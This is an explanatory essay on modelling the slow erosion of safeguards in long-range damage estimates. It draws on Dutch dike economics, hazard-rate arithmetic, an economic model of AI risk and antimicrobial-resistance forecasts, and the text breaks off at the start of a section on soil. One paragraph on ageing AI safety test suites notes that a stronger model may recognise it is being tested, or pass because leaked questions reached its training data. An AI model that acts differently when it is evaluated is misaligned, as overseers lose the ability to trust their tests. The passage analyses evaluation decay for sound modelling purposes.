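# Modelling the Slow Erosion of Safeguards in Long-Range Estimates of AI Damage

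## Damage estimates, hazards and safeguards

A long-range damage estimate is a calculation of how much harm a danger will do over decades or centuries. Governments and economists make such estimates for climate change, drug-resistant bacteria and soil loss on farmland, and economists have recently started making them for artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the AI estimates assume a single sudden, irreversible catastrophe whose probability depends on how capable AI is and how much its developers spend on safety. This leaves little room for safeguards that weaken slowly, although protection often fails that way in other fields, as when bacteria adapt to a drug or nobody replaces an inspector who retires. The question is how a model of AI damage could represent such a decline, and how much its main results depend on what the modeller assumes about it.

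A *safeguard* is anything that lowers the chance or size of harm from a hazard, such as an effective drug, a layer of topsoil, a test, a rule or a monitoring team. *Erosion* is a gradual fall in the protection that safeguards give, whatever the cause.

A Dutch sea dike is a good first example because the arithmetic is short and was needed for a real decision. In 1953, a flood in the southwest of the Netherlands killed more than 1,800 people and did damage worth 10 percent of national income, according to *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding*. The government's Delta Committee then asked the mathematician David van Dantzig how high the dikes should be. The figures below for his calculation come from TU Delft's *Optimization Example*, a chapter in an online engineering textbook.

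### The parts of an estimate

A long-range estimate of AI damage has five inputs: a path over time for the hazard, another for the safeguards, a damage function, a baseline and a discount rate.

At the coast the hazard is high water. Van Dantzig took the chance that the sea tops a dike of height h in a given year to be

P = e^(−(h − A)/B)

where A and B are constants that describe the local water levels. For South Holland, A was 1.96 metres and B was 0.33 metres. It follows that every extra 23 centimetres of dike (0.33 × ln 2) halves the yearly chance of a flood, whatever the height to begin with. A dike of 5 metres brings the chance to about 1 in 10,000, which is the figure Dutch politicians eventually chose, although van Dantzig's own optimum was 5.83 metres and 1 in 125,000. But the sea is rising. Climate Change Post's *Coastal floods* puts the recent rise off the Dutch coast at 3 millimetres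 a year, and in the formula this means that A creeps upwards. The course of A over the coming century is the path for the hazard.

The path for the safeguards is the height of the dike over time. Height is a *stock*, an amount that exists at a given date. The clay that contractors add in a year is a *flow*, an amount per unit of time, and so is the height the dike loses as the ground under it settles (Dutch soil sinks by up to 8 millimetres a year in some places). A stock changes only through its flows. In an economic model of AI risk, Gan (2026, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*) treats accumulated safety knowledge as a stock, measured so that adding ln 2, about 0.69, halves the danger. The *safeguard stock*, S, measures any accumulated protection on the same scale. At the dike, 23 centimetres of clay add 0.69 to S and so halve the danger.

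Plotted over time, the height of a real dike looks like the teeth of a saw. Every upgrade has a fixed cost, so it makes economic sense to raise a dike by a large amount and then leave it alone for several decades while its protection declines. In *Sea Level Rise and Optimal Flood Protection under Uncertainty*, Prins, van der Ploeg and van den Bremer describe construction as locking in the level of protection for some time.

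The next component is the damage function, a formula that turns a physical or technical change into a loss of income or welfare. Van Dantzig used a crude one, which assumed that if the dike failed, everything behind it would be lost. In South Holland, that meant 24.2 billion guilders. Later versions made the damage depend on the depth of the water and put a monetary value on deaths, which is a large assumption. *Economically Efficient Standards* cites a survey for the Dutch government that valued a statistical life at about 6 million euros in a flood, compared with 2.5 million in road safety.

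Estimators measure a loss against a *baseline*, the future they imagine for comparison. If the sea rises 3 millimetres a year, all of that rise counts as damage against a baseline of constant sea level, but only about 1 millimetre counts against a baseline in which the sea keeps rising at its twentieth-century average of about 2 millimetres a year. The baseline also determines how much there is to lose. The Dutch economy has grown fivefold since 1953, so the same flood would now do far more harm. For this reason, *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* argues that planners should watch the expected yearly loss, which can rise even when the chance of a flood stays the same.

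A baseline is one type of *scenario*, a description of how the future might unfold, used to compare outcomes. A forecast is a claim about what will happen. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, calls its baseline scenarios counterfactual constructions (IPCC 2014) and describes scenarios in general as "neither predictions nor forecasts" (IPCC 2023). Readers easily lose this distinction when a number is quoted without its scenario. A pessimistic scenario can also prove accurate. The Dutch study *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas* returned to van Dantzig's example fifty years later and found that the flood risk had developed in line with his pessimistic scenario.

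The last input is the *discount rate*, the yearly percentage by which a future sum loses weight. To get the *present value* of a loss in year t, divide it by (1 + r)^t, where r is the rate. At 3.5 percent, a loss of £100 thirty years from now counts as about £36 today. That was the British government's rate in HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026), and the Treasury built it out of three considerations:

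- People are impatient and prefer to have good things now (0.5 points).
- A disaster that the appraisal leaves out may upset everything (1 point).
- People will probably be richer later, so that an extra pound will do them less good (2 points).

If an estimate already includes a catastrophe in its hazard path, also keeping the full allowance for catastrophe in the discount rate counts at least some of the same danger twice.

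Modest changes in the discount rate change the result considerably. The UK government has since lowered its rate to 3 percent (University of York, 2026), which raises the £36 to £41. The review behind that change, Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), also recommended a special rate of 1.5 percent for projects that bring the most benefit when disaster strikes, such as pandemic preparedness and counter-terrorism, because money is worth more to people whom a disaster has made poor. At 1.5 percent the £100 counts as £64, so it matters whether officials would put an AI safeguard in the same class. US rates have changed more. Federal guidance replaced rates of 3 and 7 percent with a uniform 2 percent in 2023, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, and the White House budget office reinstated the older guidance in February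 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. A loss of $100 thirty years from now is worth $55 today at 2 percent and $13 at 7 percent.

Putting the parts together for a five-metre dike: a chance of 1 in 10,000 times 24.2 billion guilders is an expected loss of 2.4 million guilders a year. If that goes on for ever, its present value is the yearly loss divided by the discount rate. Van Dantzig used 1.5 percent, which gives about 160 million guilders. The British 3.5 percent would have given 69 million, with no change to the sea or the dike. (Losses that grow from year to year react to the discount rate even more strongly, which is a matter for a later section.)

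### Hazard rate and cumulative hazard

"Hazard" has an everyday sense and a statistical one. The IPCC glossary uses the everyday sense, a possible event or trend that may cause harm, such as a storm surge. In statistics, the *hazard rate* is the chance per month or year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Gan uses it for an irreversible loss of human control over AI, but it applies equally well to a flood.

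Hazard rates add up over time to the *cumulative hazard*, H. In Gan's example, a hazard rate of 0.01 a month lasts for a year, so H = 0.12. The chance that the catastrophe happens at some point in that year is 1 − e^(−H), or about 11 percent.

The probability of a first catastrophe within the year is a little under 12 percent because part of the 0.12 comes from months that the world may not reach intact. The exponential comes from dividing the year into very short slices. The chance of getting through one slice without a catastrophe is 1 minus the hazard rate times the length of the slice. The chance of getting through the whole year is the product of these chances, which approaches e^(−0.12), or about 0.887, as the slices shrink. The probability of a catastrophe is therefore about 0.113.

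When the cumulative hazard H is small, it nearly equals the probability of catastrophe, and people often treat the two as the same thing. The difference grows with the danger, and H can exceed 1, which a probability cannot. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to H = ln 4, or about 1.39. Halving the hazard rate throughout lowers H to 0.69 but lowers the probability only to 50 percent. Doubling the protection therefore roughly halves the probability only if it was low to start with.

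Erosion makes the hazard rate climb. If the same five-metre dike stood where the ground sinks by the full 8 millimetres a year and the sea rises by 3, it would lose 11 millimetres a year against the water. That is 23 centimetres in 21 years, so the hazard rate would double every 21 years, rising over a century from 1 in 10,000 a year to about 1 in 360. The cumulative hazard for the century would be 0.081, compared with 0.010 for a dike with steady protection, and the chance of at least one flood would be just under 8 percent instead of 1 percent. Roughly half of the cumulative hazard would fall in the last 21 years. An estimator who stopped at year 50 would find a 1.3 percent chance of flooding instead of 0.5 percent, and might reasonably conclude that the sinking hardly mattered.

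This calculation also assumes that nobody does anything for a hundred years. The extra flooding then costs about 1.7 billion guilders in expectation, before discounting. Raising the dike by 1.1 metres at the start would more than cancel the decline, and would cost about 154 million guilders at the Delta Committee's prices (110 million to begin the work, then 40.1 million per metre). The estimated cost of the same erosion is therefore about eleven times as high if the estimator assumes no *repair* (work that restores or replaces lost protection).

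The dike in this example loses a fixed number of millimetres each year. A safeguard stock might instead lose a fixed fraction each year. The equation for that is in the later section on AI safety knowledge.

### State and step hazard

Some dangers accumulate as time passes, while others come with a change and generally don't depend on how long the change takes. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces this distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It illustrates the first kind with an asteroid of a given size, which is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Applied to AI, *state hazard* accrues with time spent at a given level of capability, because a deployed model has more chances to do harm the longer it runs. *Step hazard* accrues with each advance to a higher level, when developers train a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet.

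Suppose the people behind the dike decide to drain three neighbouring lakes for farmland. Each draining puts water pressure on untried banks and carries a one-time hazard of 0.02. Living behind the banks carries a hazard of 0.001 a year. If they drain the lakes over 30 years, the cumulative hazard is 0.06 from the drainings and 0.03 from living behind the banks. If they take 60 years, the drainings still contribute 0.06, but living behind the banks contributes 0.06 as well. Going slowly makes the project more dangerous unless the builders use the extra time to improve the banks.

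Gan's formula for AI has the same structure:

hazard rate = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best current model, and the pace is how fast F is rising. The state hazard h(F) is a rate per month. The step hazard k(F) is measured per unit of capability gained, so the formula multiplies it by the pace. The last factor, protection from the safeguard stock, reduces both hazards in the same proportion. This is a simplification, since a tool for monitoring deployed models might do nothing about the dangers of training the next one.

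*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) notes that during a pause in development, when the pace is zero, the step hazard stops, while the state hazard continues at the frozen level of capability and falls as safety knowledge grows. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) points out that slowing down without stopping gives knowledge more months to grow before each level arrives, but also lets state hazard accrue over more months at each level, and that the functions in the formula determine which effect is larger. Erosion adds a third effect if safeguards weaken with time, because the additional months give them longer to weaken.

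### Four kinds of erosion

Protection can decline for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ accordingly.

| Kind | What happens | At the dike |
|---|---|---|
| Wear | The safeguard itself weakens | The dike sinks with the ground beneath it |
| Obsolescence | The same safeguard meets a stronger hazard | The sea rises against an unchanged dike |
| Withdrawal | Somebody cuts a rule or a budget | Parliament relaxes the legal standard or stops paying for repairs |
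| Drift | Practice departs from the rule on paper | The law still requires inspections, but inspectors skip them |

Dutch law requires a periodic test of every dike, and the reasons that *Economically Efficient Standards* lists include general degradation and subsidence (wear) and climate change (obsolescence). Van Dantzig's formula doesn't distinguish between wear and obsolescence, because the chance of a flood depends only on the difference h − A. A dike that sinks by a centimetre therefore has the same effect as a sea that rises by a centimetre. Nobody could tell from a record of floods which had happened, but this hardly matters for a dike, because adding clay fixes both problems.

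Withdrawal is usually the easiest to date because someone recorded the decision. Drift leaves the documents unchanged. In 1995, when high water on the Rhine and Meuse forced more than 250,000 people to leave their homes, the river defences fell short of the legal standard in some places. The shortfall alone does not show whether the cause was drift, with the authorities becoming lax about their own rule, or wear that nobody had yet repaired.

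A model of safeguard erosion should not count drops in estimated protection that only correct an earlier estimate. Engineers built some Dutch river dikes for water levels that occur once in 1,250 years, but a later national analysis found that the chance of failure was often nearer 1 in 100 a year, because the ground under and inside a dike can give way before water comes over the top. *Optimization Example* reports this as a correction to earlier expectations, and the dikes had not necessarily become weaker. An analyst who reads two such estimates as a trend will mistake the correction for decay.

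It is harder to tell wear from obsolescence in a fixed test suite for AI models. Suppose a developer wrote a set of tasks two years ago to look for dangerous behaviour before each release, has not changed it since, and finds that it now catches less. The more obvious explanation is obsolescence, because the models have become stronger while the tests have stayed the same. A stronger model may work out that it is being tested, or may have abilities that none of the tasks cover. But the suite may also have worn, even though nobody has edited it, if the questions got onto the internet and from there into training data. Even a weak model could then pass because it had seen the answers.

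In principle, one could separate wear from obsolescence by training a model today that is only as capable as the models of two years ago, then running the suite on it. Anything the suite misses now but would have caught then is wear, and the rest of the loss is obsolescence. Two other kinds of erosion are drift, as when a manager approves a release after running half the suite because the deadline is close, and withdrawal, as when a company deletes the suite from its safety policy. All four could affect the same suite within a month.

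The main risk for a modeller is double counting. In Gan's formula, h(F) is the danger before any safety knowledge, and it rises with capability in the numerical example. A modeller can represent obsolescence as a stronger hazard in h(F) or as lost protection in S. Either choice is defensible, but a model that includes both, fitted to the same evidence, will overstate the danger.

### Three ways erosion enters an estimate

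An estimator may know why protection is falling and still not know how the fall affects the damage. Later sections discuss three possibilities, and the estimator's choice among them probably matters as much as any single parameter.

Erosion can raise the chance of a sudden catastrophe. As a dike sinks, the hazard rate climbs for decades with no visible effect, and the whole loss arrives in one night if it arrives at all. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a similar mounting extinction risk from AI, which "builds up gradually in the background", though there the hazard rate rises because consumption grows, and no safeguard has to weaken. The damage estimate then depends heavily on whether the catastrophe is *absorbing*, meaning that the model allows no recovery from it. Van Dantzig's model of flooding does allow recovery. For the original dike of 3.25 metres, with a flood about every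 50 years, his formula gives a present value of 32 billion guilders for the losses. This exceeds the 24.2 billion that one flood destroys because people drain the land, rebuild and lose everything again. Human extinction can happen only once, and a model of it has to count the loss of everything that would have come afterwards.

Erosion can also cause a *flow loss*, damage that recurs or grows each year while the economy keeps running. Even if the ageing dike never breaches, salt water can seep under it, so that the pumps run longer each winter and the harvest shrinks a little. A hazard rate doesn't capture this damage, and an estimator who looked only at the probability of a flood would put it at zero. Estimating it requires a damage function that links the state of the dike to each year's income, and a baseline harvest for comparison.

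Erosion can also bring the system to a *threshold*, a level of some slow variable beyond which damage or hazard jumps. Dikes can fail this way through a process engineers call piping. Water flowing through the sandy layers beneath a clay dike carries sand away and hollows out a channel that grows backwards under the dike. The dike holds while the channel is short, but once the channel runs all the way through, the dike can collapse at a water level it withstood the year before. Years of good performance are weak evidence that the dike is safe, because the record looks much the same whether the channel is a metre long or nearly through. A smooth curve fitted to that record will miss the jump.

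## Antimicrobial resistance: a protection worn down by use

*Antimicrobial resistance* (AMR) is the ability of microbes to survive drugs that used to kill them. Antibiotics lose their protection because doctors use them, whereas a dike sinks at the same speed whether or not high water ever reaches it. Each course of treatment kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves a few resistant ones, which multiply and spread to other people.

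Antimicrobial resistance (AMR) is mostly obsolescence in the previous section's terms, since the drug molecule stays the same while the bacteria change. But antibiotics favour the bacteria that resist them, whereas building a dike doesn't make the sea rise. The speed of erosion therefore depends on how people use the safeguard, a factor missing from the dike calculation. Researchers have also forecast AMR deaths to 2050, and economists have estimated the cost, so readers can trace a headline figure back to its assumptions.

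### Drug effectiveness as a stock

Laxminarayan and Brown (2000), in *Economics of Antibiotic Resistance*, treat a drug's effectiveness as a natural resource, like ore in a mine. They measure it as w, the share of infections that the drug can still cure.

Suppose doctors give the drug to a fraction f of infected patients. It clears infections with ordinary bacteria and does nothing to resistant ones. Resistance may also carry a handicap (a thicker cell wall, for instance, takes resources to build), so that without treatment a resistant infection clears up a little sooner than an ordinary one. Biologists call this handicap the *fitness cost*, written c here. Both types of bacteria infect new people equally well in the model, so transmission cancels out in the comparison between them. The number of resistant infections per ordinary infection then grows at the rate f − c, and the stock of effectiveness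 changes at the rate

dw/dt = −(f − c) × w × (1 − w)

where the unit of time is the average length of a curable infection under treatment.

If doctors prescribe at a steady rate, the ratio of resistant to ordinary infections doubles at equal intervals. Laxminarayan and Brown put natural resistance, before any treatment, at about one bacterium in a million. If infections start from the same ratio, resistance takes 20 doublings to reach half of them and about 7 more to reach 99 percent. After 13 doublings it is still below 1 percent. A hospital could therefore use up almost half of a drug's useful life while seeing hardly any resistant infections, and its doctors might reasonably conclude that the drug remained effective.

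A stock that loses a fixed fraction each year loses the most at the start, when it is largest. An antibiotic loses little effectiveness in its early years, so a modeller who fitted that kind of decay to those years would estimate a rate near zero and miss the later collapse.

We can convert w to the scale of the safeguard stock, S, on which adding 0.69 halves the danger. Suppose an infection kills 2 percent of patients if the drug works and 20 percent if it fails. When w falls from 100 to 90 percent, the average death rate rises from 2 to 3.8 percent, so deaths nearly double and S falls by 0.64. When w falls from 50 to 40 percent, the death rate rises from 11 to 12.8 percent and S falls by only 0.15. Measured this way, most of the protection is lost while the drug still works for most patients.

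Some of this erosion is worth accepting. *Bacterial Resistance and the Optimal Use of Antibiotics* (Laxminarayan, 2001) points out that a hospital that only wanted to minimise resistance could stop using antibiotics altogether. A prescription cures one patient and protects the people that patient would have infected. It also uses up a little of the effectiveness that later patients will need, which neither doctor nor patient has much reason to consider. In the economists' model, a planner would still prescribe antibiotics after taking into account the effectiveness each prescription uses up.

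### Recovery and new drugs

If the fraction of patients treated, f, is below the fitness cost, c, the share of infections that are resistant falls and effectiveness, w, rises again. If f equals c, w stays constant. A change in prescribing can therefore have a disproportionate effect. With f = 0.3 and c = 0.1, the ratio of resistant to ordinary infections grows at a rate of 0.2. Cutting prescriptions by a third would halve that growth, and cutting them by two thirds would stop it.

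The evidence on the size of c is mixed. Laxminarayan cites some studies in which resistance clearly reduces bacteria's fitness and others in which the reduction is negligible, and notes that further mutations can restore fitness. Laxminarayan and Brown used twelve years of records from Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, covering one species of bacterium and two antibiotics, gentamicin and tobramycin. Their estimate of c was positive and statistically significant, but they set c to zero in their main calculations to study effectiveness as a resource that runs out.

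Even where recovery happens, it can be fragile. In one hospital that Laxminarayan describes, resistance to gentamicin fell after doctors switched to related drugs, then returned rapidly when they brought gentamicin back. One possible reason, based on the equation, is that resistance that has fallen back only to 1 percent needs about 7 doublings to reach one half again, compared with 20 the first time. A drug that works for 99 percent of patients may therefore be nearly new or close to losing its usefulness, and the percentage alone doesn't show which.

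New drugs add to the stock by an amount that also depends on c. Laxminarayan's version of the model has several drugs, and at its steady state the fraction of patients treated with each drug equals that drug's fitness cost. Four drugs with a fitness cost of 0.1 each would allow doctors to treat 40 percent of patients indefinitely. To treat everyone indefinitely, the fitness costs have to add up to 1. Below that total, a hospital must leave some patients untreated or let its drugs lose effectiveness.

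If resistance doesn't make bacteria less fit, a new drug only delays the loss of effective treatment. Splitting patients equally between two equally durable drugs halves the rate at which each loses effectiveness. This also assumes that the new drug is fully effective at first, which is optimistic. According to *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, published in the *Lancet* in 2024, most antibiotics in the later stages of development derive from existing classes, and researchers often find resistance to a drug before it goes on sale.

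### How the deaths forecast works

None of this biology appears explicitly in the standard forecast of AMR deaths. Vollset, Altay and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting the Fallout from AMR*, extrapolate past trends instead. Most of them work at the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle, which produces global estimates of deaths by cause. Their method has six steps:

1. They take estimates of the deaths due to bacterial resistance from 1990 to 2021. A death counts as "due to" resistance if the patient would have lived had the same infection been curable with ordinary drugs.
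2. They divide these deaths by all deaths from the same group of causes, which gives the share due to resistance. They convert the shares to log-odds, ln(share ÷ (1 − share)), so that no forecast can go below 0 or above 100 percent.
3. They extrapolate the shares with twelve sub-models. Six continue the average yearly change, and differ in how heavily they weight recent years. The other six relate the share to a country's level of development, as measured by an index of income, education and fertility, and then add a straight-line trend for whatever development doesn't explain.
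4. They fit every sub-model to the data for 1990 to 2011 and compare its predictions with the estimates for 2012 to 2021. More accurate sub-models get more weight.
5. They refit the sub-models to all the years up to 2021, project them to 2050 and take the weighted average.
6. They multiply the projected shares by a separate forecast of deaths from each cause, broken down by age, sex and country.

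Estimated deaths due to resistance rise 60 percent, from 1.15 million in 2022 to 1.84 million in 2050. The estimated total for 2025 to 2050 is 38.5 million, with an uncertainty interval of 32 to 45 million.

The test in step 4 is a strength, since many long-range estimates have no such check. But it covers only ten years, while the forecast covers almost thirty. The test period also ends with two pandemic years, in which other infectious diseases declined. In addition, the *Lancet* study describes resistance data from before 2000 as exceptionally sparse.

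### Trend or mechanism

The extrapolation has some basis in biology. In Laxminarayan and Brown's equation, the log-odds of resistance change linearly over time if prescribing is steady. The six sub-models that continue the yearly change also work in log-odds, though they apply them to shares of deaths rather than shares of infections. A linear trend in log-odds is therefore reasonable if prescribing continues much as before.

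In the equation, the slope of the line is f − c, so a change in prescribing changes the forecast, whereas the extrapolation takes its slope from the past. The IHME researchers use data on antibiotic consumption to fill gaps in their estimates of past resistance, but none of the twelve sub-models has a variable for future consumption, so the forecast can't show what would happen if doctors prescribed a third less. Vollset and colleagues suggest that later versions might include scenarios for more careful prescribing, if enough data exist.

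Extrapolating a total can also mislead when a small part of it is growing fast, a weakness that Vollset and colleagues partly acknowledge. They forecast resistance as a whole, without separating the many combinations of bacterium and drug. In the *Lancet* study, deaths due to resistance of all kinds rose by about 8 percent between 1990 and 2021, while deaths due to carbapenem resistance in gram-negative bacteria rose by 70 percent, from 127,000 to 216,000 a year. (Carbapenems are antibiotics that many doctors keep as a last resort. Gram-negative bacteria have an extra outer membrane and tend to be harder to treat.) The nearly flat trend in the total is a poor guide to what happens once the fast-growing part has become large.

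A full model of the mechanism would need prescribing rates and fitness costs for each combination of pathogen and drug. The *Lancet* study covers 84 combinations in 204 countries and territories, many of which lack even basic laboratory data. The IHME approach is probably the best available for a central forecast, but it is a much weaker guide to how bad things could get, because a trend reflects only the kinds of change that have already happened.

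### More deaths, but a lower death rate

Most of the 60 percent rise comes from population growth and ageing rather than from antibiotics losing their protection. There will be many more old people, who are the most likely to die of an infection. Vollset and colleagues also calculate an age-standardised death rate, which removes the effect of population growth and ageing, and this falls from 14.5 to 12.1 per 100,000 between 2022 and 2050. Over the same period, deaths due to resistance more than double among people aged 70 and over and fall by half among children under five.

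Here too, the choice of damage measure matters, since the same forecast can show a rise of 60 percent or of about 5 percent. The lower figure counts the burden in *disability-adjusted life years* (DALYs), which add up years of life lost and years lived in poor health. It is lower because an older person who dies loses fewer years.

The falling death rate doesn't show that drugs are staying effective either. The *Lancet* study separates the causes of the change in deaths *associated* with resistance between 1990 and 2019. This wider count includes every death from a resistant infection, whether or not a working drug would have saved the patient.

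| Cause of the change, 1990 to 2019 | Effect on yearly deaths |
|---|---|
| Population growth | +1,740,000 |
| Ageing | +792,000 |
| Lower death rate from sepsis | −3,090,000 |
| Change in the mix of infections | −181,000 |
| Change in the mix of bacteria | +227,000 |
| Larger share of bacteria resistant | +675,000 |
| Net change | +163,000 |

These patients die of *sepsis*, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Vaccines, clean water and better hospitals made it much rarer among children. Resistance on its own would have added 675,000 deaths a year, 14 percent of the 1990 total, but the total rose by only 3 percent because other safeguards improved. An analyst who saw only the yearly death toll would have seen almost no erosion in thirty years. A model with only one safeguard stock has the same problem, since a gain in one kind of protection can hide a loss in another.

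The *Lancet* study also makes a slightly different forecast of 1.91 million deaths due to resistance in 2050 and 39.1 million from 2025 to 2050. It uses the same method as Vollset and colleagues but applies the shares to 19 groups of causes instead of their 22, which may explain part of the gap. The difference is about 4 percent in 2050, well inside either study's uncertainty interval.

Revisions to past estimates can be mistaken for changes in the death toll. The first comprehensive study, *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance in 2019* (2022), estimated that resistance caused 1.27 million deaths that year. The 2024 study lowered the 2019 figure to 1.20 million and estimated 1.14 million deaths for 2021. Comparing the original 2019 figure with the 2021 figure would show a 10 percent fall, about half of which is due to the revision.

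### Four alternative futures

Vollset and colleagues compare their reference forecast with four scenarios.

| Scenario | Main assumption | Deaths, 2025 to 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs | A steady supply of new drugs halves the share of deaths due to resistant gram-negative bacteria by 2036 | 10.2 million fewer |
| Better care | By 2030, death rates from serious infections everywhere match those in the top 15 percent of health systems | 89.8 million fewer |
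| Combined | Both of these, plus full coverage with six vaccines and an end to unsafe water and sanitation by 2050 | 110.0 million fewer |
| Pessimistic | Past trends continue at an unfavourable rate | 6.7 million more |

Better care prevents more than twice as many deaths as resistance causes in the reference forecast, because it also saves people with infections that existing drugs can cure, who now die because they get the drugs too late or not at all.

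In the new-drugs scenario, the gram-negative share falls in a straight line until 2036 and then stays constant until 2050. The scenario therefore assumes that, for the last fourteen years, new drugs repair the protection exactly as fast as resistance wears it down, with no process that could make this fail.

The largest economic figure depends on the pessimistic scenario. Vollset and colleagues rank past rates of change across countries and years and use the 15th percentile as a plausibly bad rate. In six of the sub-models, this rate applies to the share of deaths due to resistance, and in the other six it applies to the development index. The second six produce the bad future by slowing economic and social development, so bacteria become more dangerous in them only to the extent that resistance has accompanied poverty in the past. The scenario adds 6.7 million deaths to the reference forecast,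 an increase of 17 percent, which is rather mild by the standards of this literature.

### From deaths to dollars

Countryman and McDonnell (2025), in *Modelling the Global Economic Impact of Antimicrobial Resistance in Humans*, estimate how these futures would affect income. They use a *computable general equilibrium* (CGE) model, which solves for prices and quantities in all markets at once, so that a shock to hospitals or hotels spreads to the rest of the economy. The model covers 122 countries individually and the rest in four groups. It is static, meaning they solve it separately for 2030, 2040 and 2050 without tracing how one year's losses reduce the next year's investment.

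They feed in five shocks for each country: changes in population, the labour force, health costs, tourism and spending on hospitality. In the pessimistic scenario, the world economy in 2050 is $1.67 trillion smaller than in the baseline, or 0.825 percent. Hospital costs are $176 billion a year higher. (One sentence of the paper has "million", but the results table and the companion report have "billion".)

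| Source of the change in world income, 2050 | Pessimistic scenario (−0.825%) | Combined scenario (+0.489%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tourism | 31.4% | 26.3% |
| Hospitality | 27.4% | 22.2% |
| Labour | 25.4% | 35.3% |
| Health costs | 15.7% | 14.4% |
| Population | 0.1% | 1.9% |

Tourism and hospitality account for about 59 percent of the pessimistic loss, or almost $1 trillion. Without them, the loss would be roughly $690 billion. The headline figure therefore depends mainly on how many people would cancel holidays and avoid restaurants because of drug-resistant bacteria.

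*Forecasting the Fallout from AMR*, a companion report by McDonnell, Countryman and colleagues (2024), explains where the tourism figures come from. The researchers reviewed about 120 studies and found too little evidence to produce inputs for the model, so they asked experts. Of the 85 people they invited, 21 agreed to take part and 17 gave answers that were used in the numerical estimates. Most were specialists in AMR, not tourism. They estimated how tourism activity would change if the AMR death rate changed by amounts ranging from a halving to an eightfold rise. The researchers fitted a line through the answers and then adjusted the results for how well each country might withstand the shock.

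The published evidence on disease and tourism comes mostly from outbreaks, such as Ebola, SARS and COVID-19, which are easier to study because economists can compare the months before and after. But travellers respond more strongly to new diseases than to familiar ones, and resistance is a slow change in diseases that people already know. Malaria is a closer match, and for it McDonnell and colleagues found one study with a sizeable effect on tourism and another with a weak and statistically insignificant one. The experts' answers may therefore be too high for gradual erosion. They could also be too low if resistance produced a frightening outbreak, but the pessimistic scenario includes no sudden events.

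The way the shocks enter the model probably raises the estimated loss further. Countryman and McDonnell represent the fall in tourism as a fall in productivity across the whole economy, sized to reduce income by the amount implied by tourism's share of output. They represent lower spending on hospitality as a fall in that industry's productivity. A fall in productivity destroys output, whereas in reality people who skip a holiday can spend the money on something else, and some hotel workers can find other jobs. They also restrict how easily labour and capital can move between industries, to prevent implausible growth in the industries without a shock. There are reasons for each choice, but together they give the modelled economy fewer ways to adapt over a quarter of a century than a real one would probably have.

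The damage function can change which safeguard looks best. Better treatment averts nearly nine times as many deaths as new drugs (89.8 million against 10.2 million), but adds only about a third as much to world income in 2050 ($269 billion against $743 billion). The vast majority of the deaths it averts come from infections that aren't resistant, so averting them does little to reduce the resistance-related costs and fears that drive the model. Many of the people it saves also live in poor countries, where an extra worker adds little to world income.

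McDonnell and colleagues value health separately, counting each DALY at the country's average income. With health included, better treatment is worth $776 billion and new drugs $917 billion, a much smaller gap than without it. This method still values a year of life more in a rich country than in a poor one. Valuing it equally everywhere would favour better treatment further, and might well put it ahead.

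### What the losses are measured against

The $1.67 trillion figure counts only the additional loss if resistance turns out worse than its historical trend. The baseline, in which that trend continues, already includes 38.5 million deaths due to resistance from 2025 to 2050, and yearly hospital costs from resistance that rise from $66 billion today to $159 billion in 2050. The figure excludes these deaths and costs.

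A trend baseline is reasonable for a government that wants to know what changing its policy would achieve. It is misleading as an estimate of what resistance costs, and the headline is easy to read that way. To isolate the effect of erosion, one would compare the trend with a future in which resistance stays at today's level while population and other risks change as forecast. McDonnell and colleagues mention that IHME ran such a projection, but the $1.67 trillion doesn't come from it.

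The baseline also affects which countries appear to lose most. In the pessimistic scenario, upper-middle-income countries lose 1.26 percent of their income, high-income countries 0.71 percent, and low-income countries 0.34 percent. Yet resistant infections already take up about 2 percent of health spending in the typical low-income country, compared with 0.4 percent in the typical high-income one. The results exclude any loss already in the baseline, so part of the explanation is probably that a country whose trend is already poor has less room to fall below it.

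Death counts also depend on the baseline. For 2050, the *Lancet* forecast gives 1.91 million deaths attributable to resistance, compared with a world in which the same infections are curable, and 8.22 million associated with resistance, compared with a world in which the infections never happen. The smaller figure is more useful for questions about new drugs, and the larger for questions about vaccines. The larger figure tends to be cited more widely. *The Global Impact of Bacterial Antimicrobial Resistance*, a commentary from April 2026, opens with the 8.2 million and describes a "substantial proportion" of those deaths as directly attributable to resistance; in the forecast, the proportion is 23 percent.

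The best-known estimate comes from the Review on Antimicrobial Resistance, which the economist Jim O'Neill led for the British government. In 2014 it projected 10 million deaths a year by 2050 and a loss of $100 trillion. The Review commissioned the underlying studies from the consultancy KPMG and the research institute RAND, years before anyone had comprehensive global data on deaths from resistance. It called the estimates broad-brush, and they drew scientific criticism. The 10 million figure is about five times the 1.91 million estimate and only modestly higher than the 8.22 million one. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the Review included malaria and HIV and covered far fewer kinds of bacteria.

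The $100 trillion must be a total over many years, since Countryman and McDonnell's figures imply a world economy of about $200 trillion in 2050. Their pessimistic scenario has losses of $262 billion in 2030, $790 billion in 2040 and $1.67 trillion in 2050. Joining these points with straight lines, starting from zero in 2025, gives a total of about $18 trillion by 2050 before discounting. That is less than a fifth of the Review's figure, but the two totals cover different losses. The Review and a later study by the World Bank (2017) concentrated on lost labour and the cost of resistance and left out tourism and hospitality, which make up most of the newer loss. If tourism and hospitality made up the same share of the loss every year, removing them would leave about $7.5 trillion. The gap between that and $100 trillion reflects different diseases, data and baselines, and is not evidence that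 bacteria have become less resistant since 2014.

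## Soil degradation: a decline hidden by substitutes

Farmland degrades when rain and wind carry topsoil away faster than new soil forms, or when crops remove more nutrients than return to the ground. Topsoil is a safeguard against poor harvests because it stores the water and nutrients that plants need between rains. Losing it usually causes a flow loss rather than a sudden catastrophe. Farmers can make up for much of that loss with fertiliser, so harvests can stay level for decades while the soil degrades.

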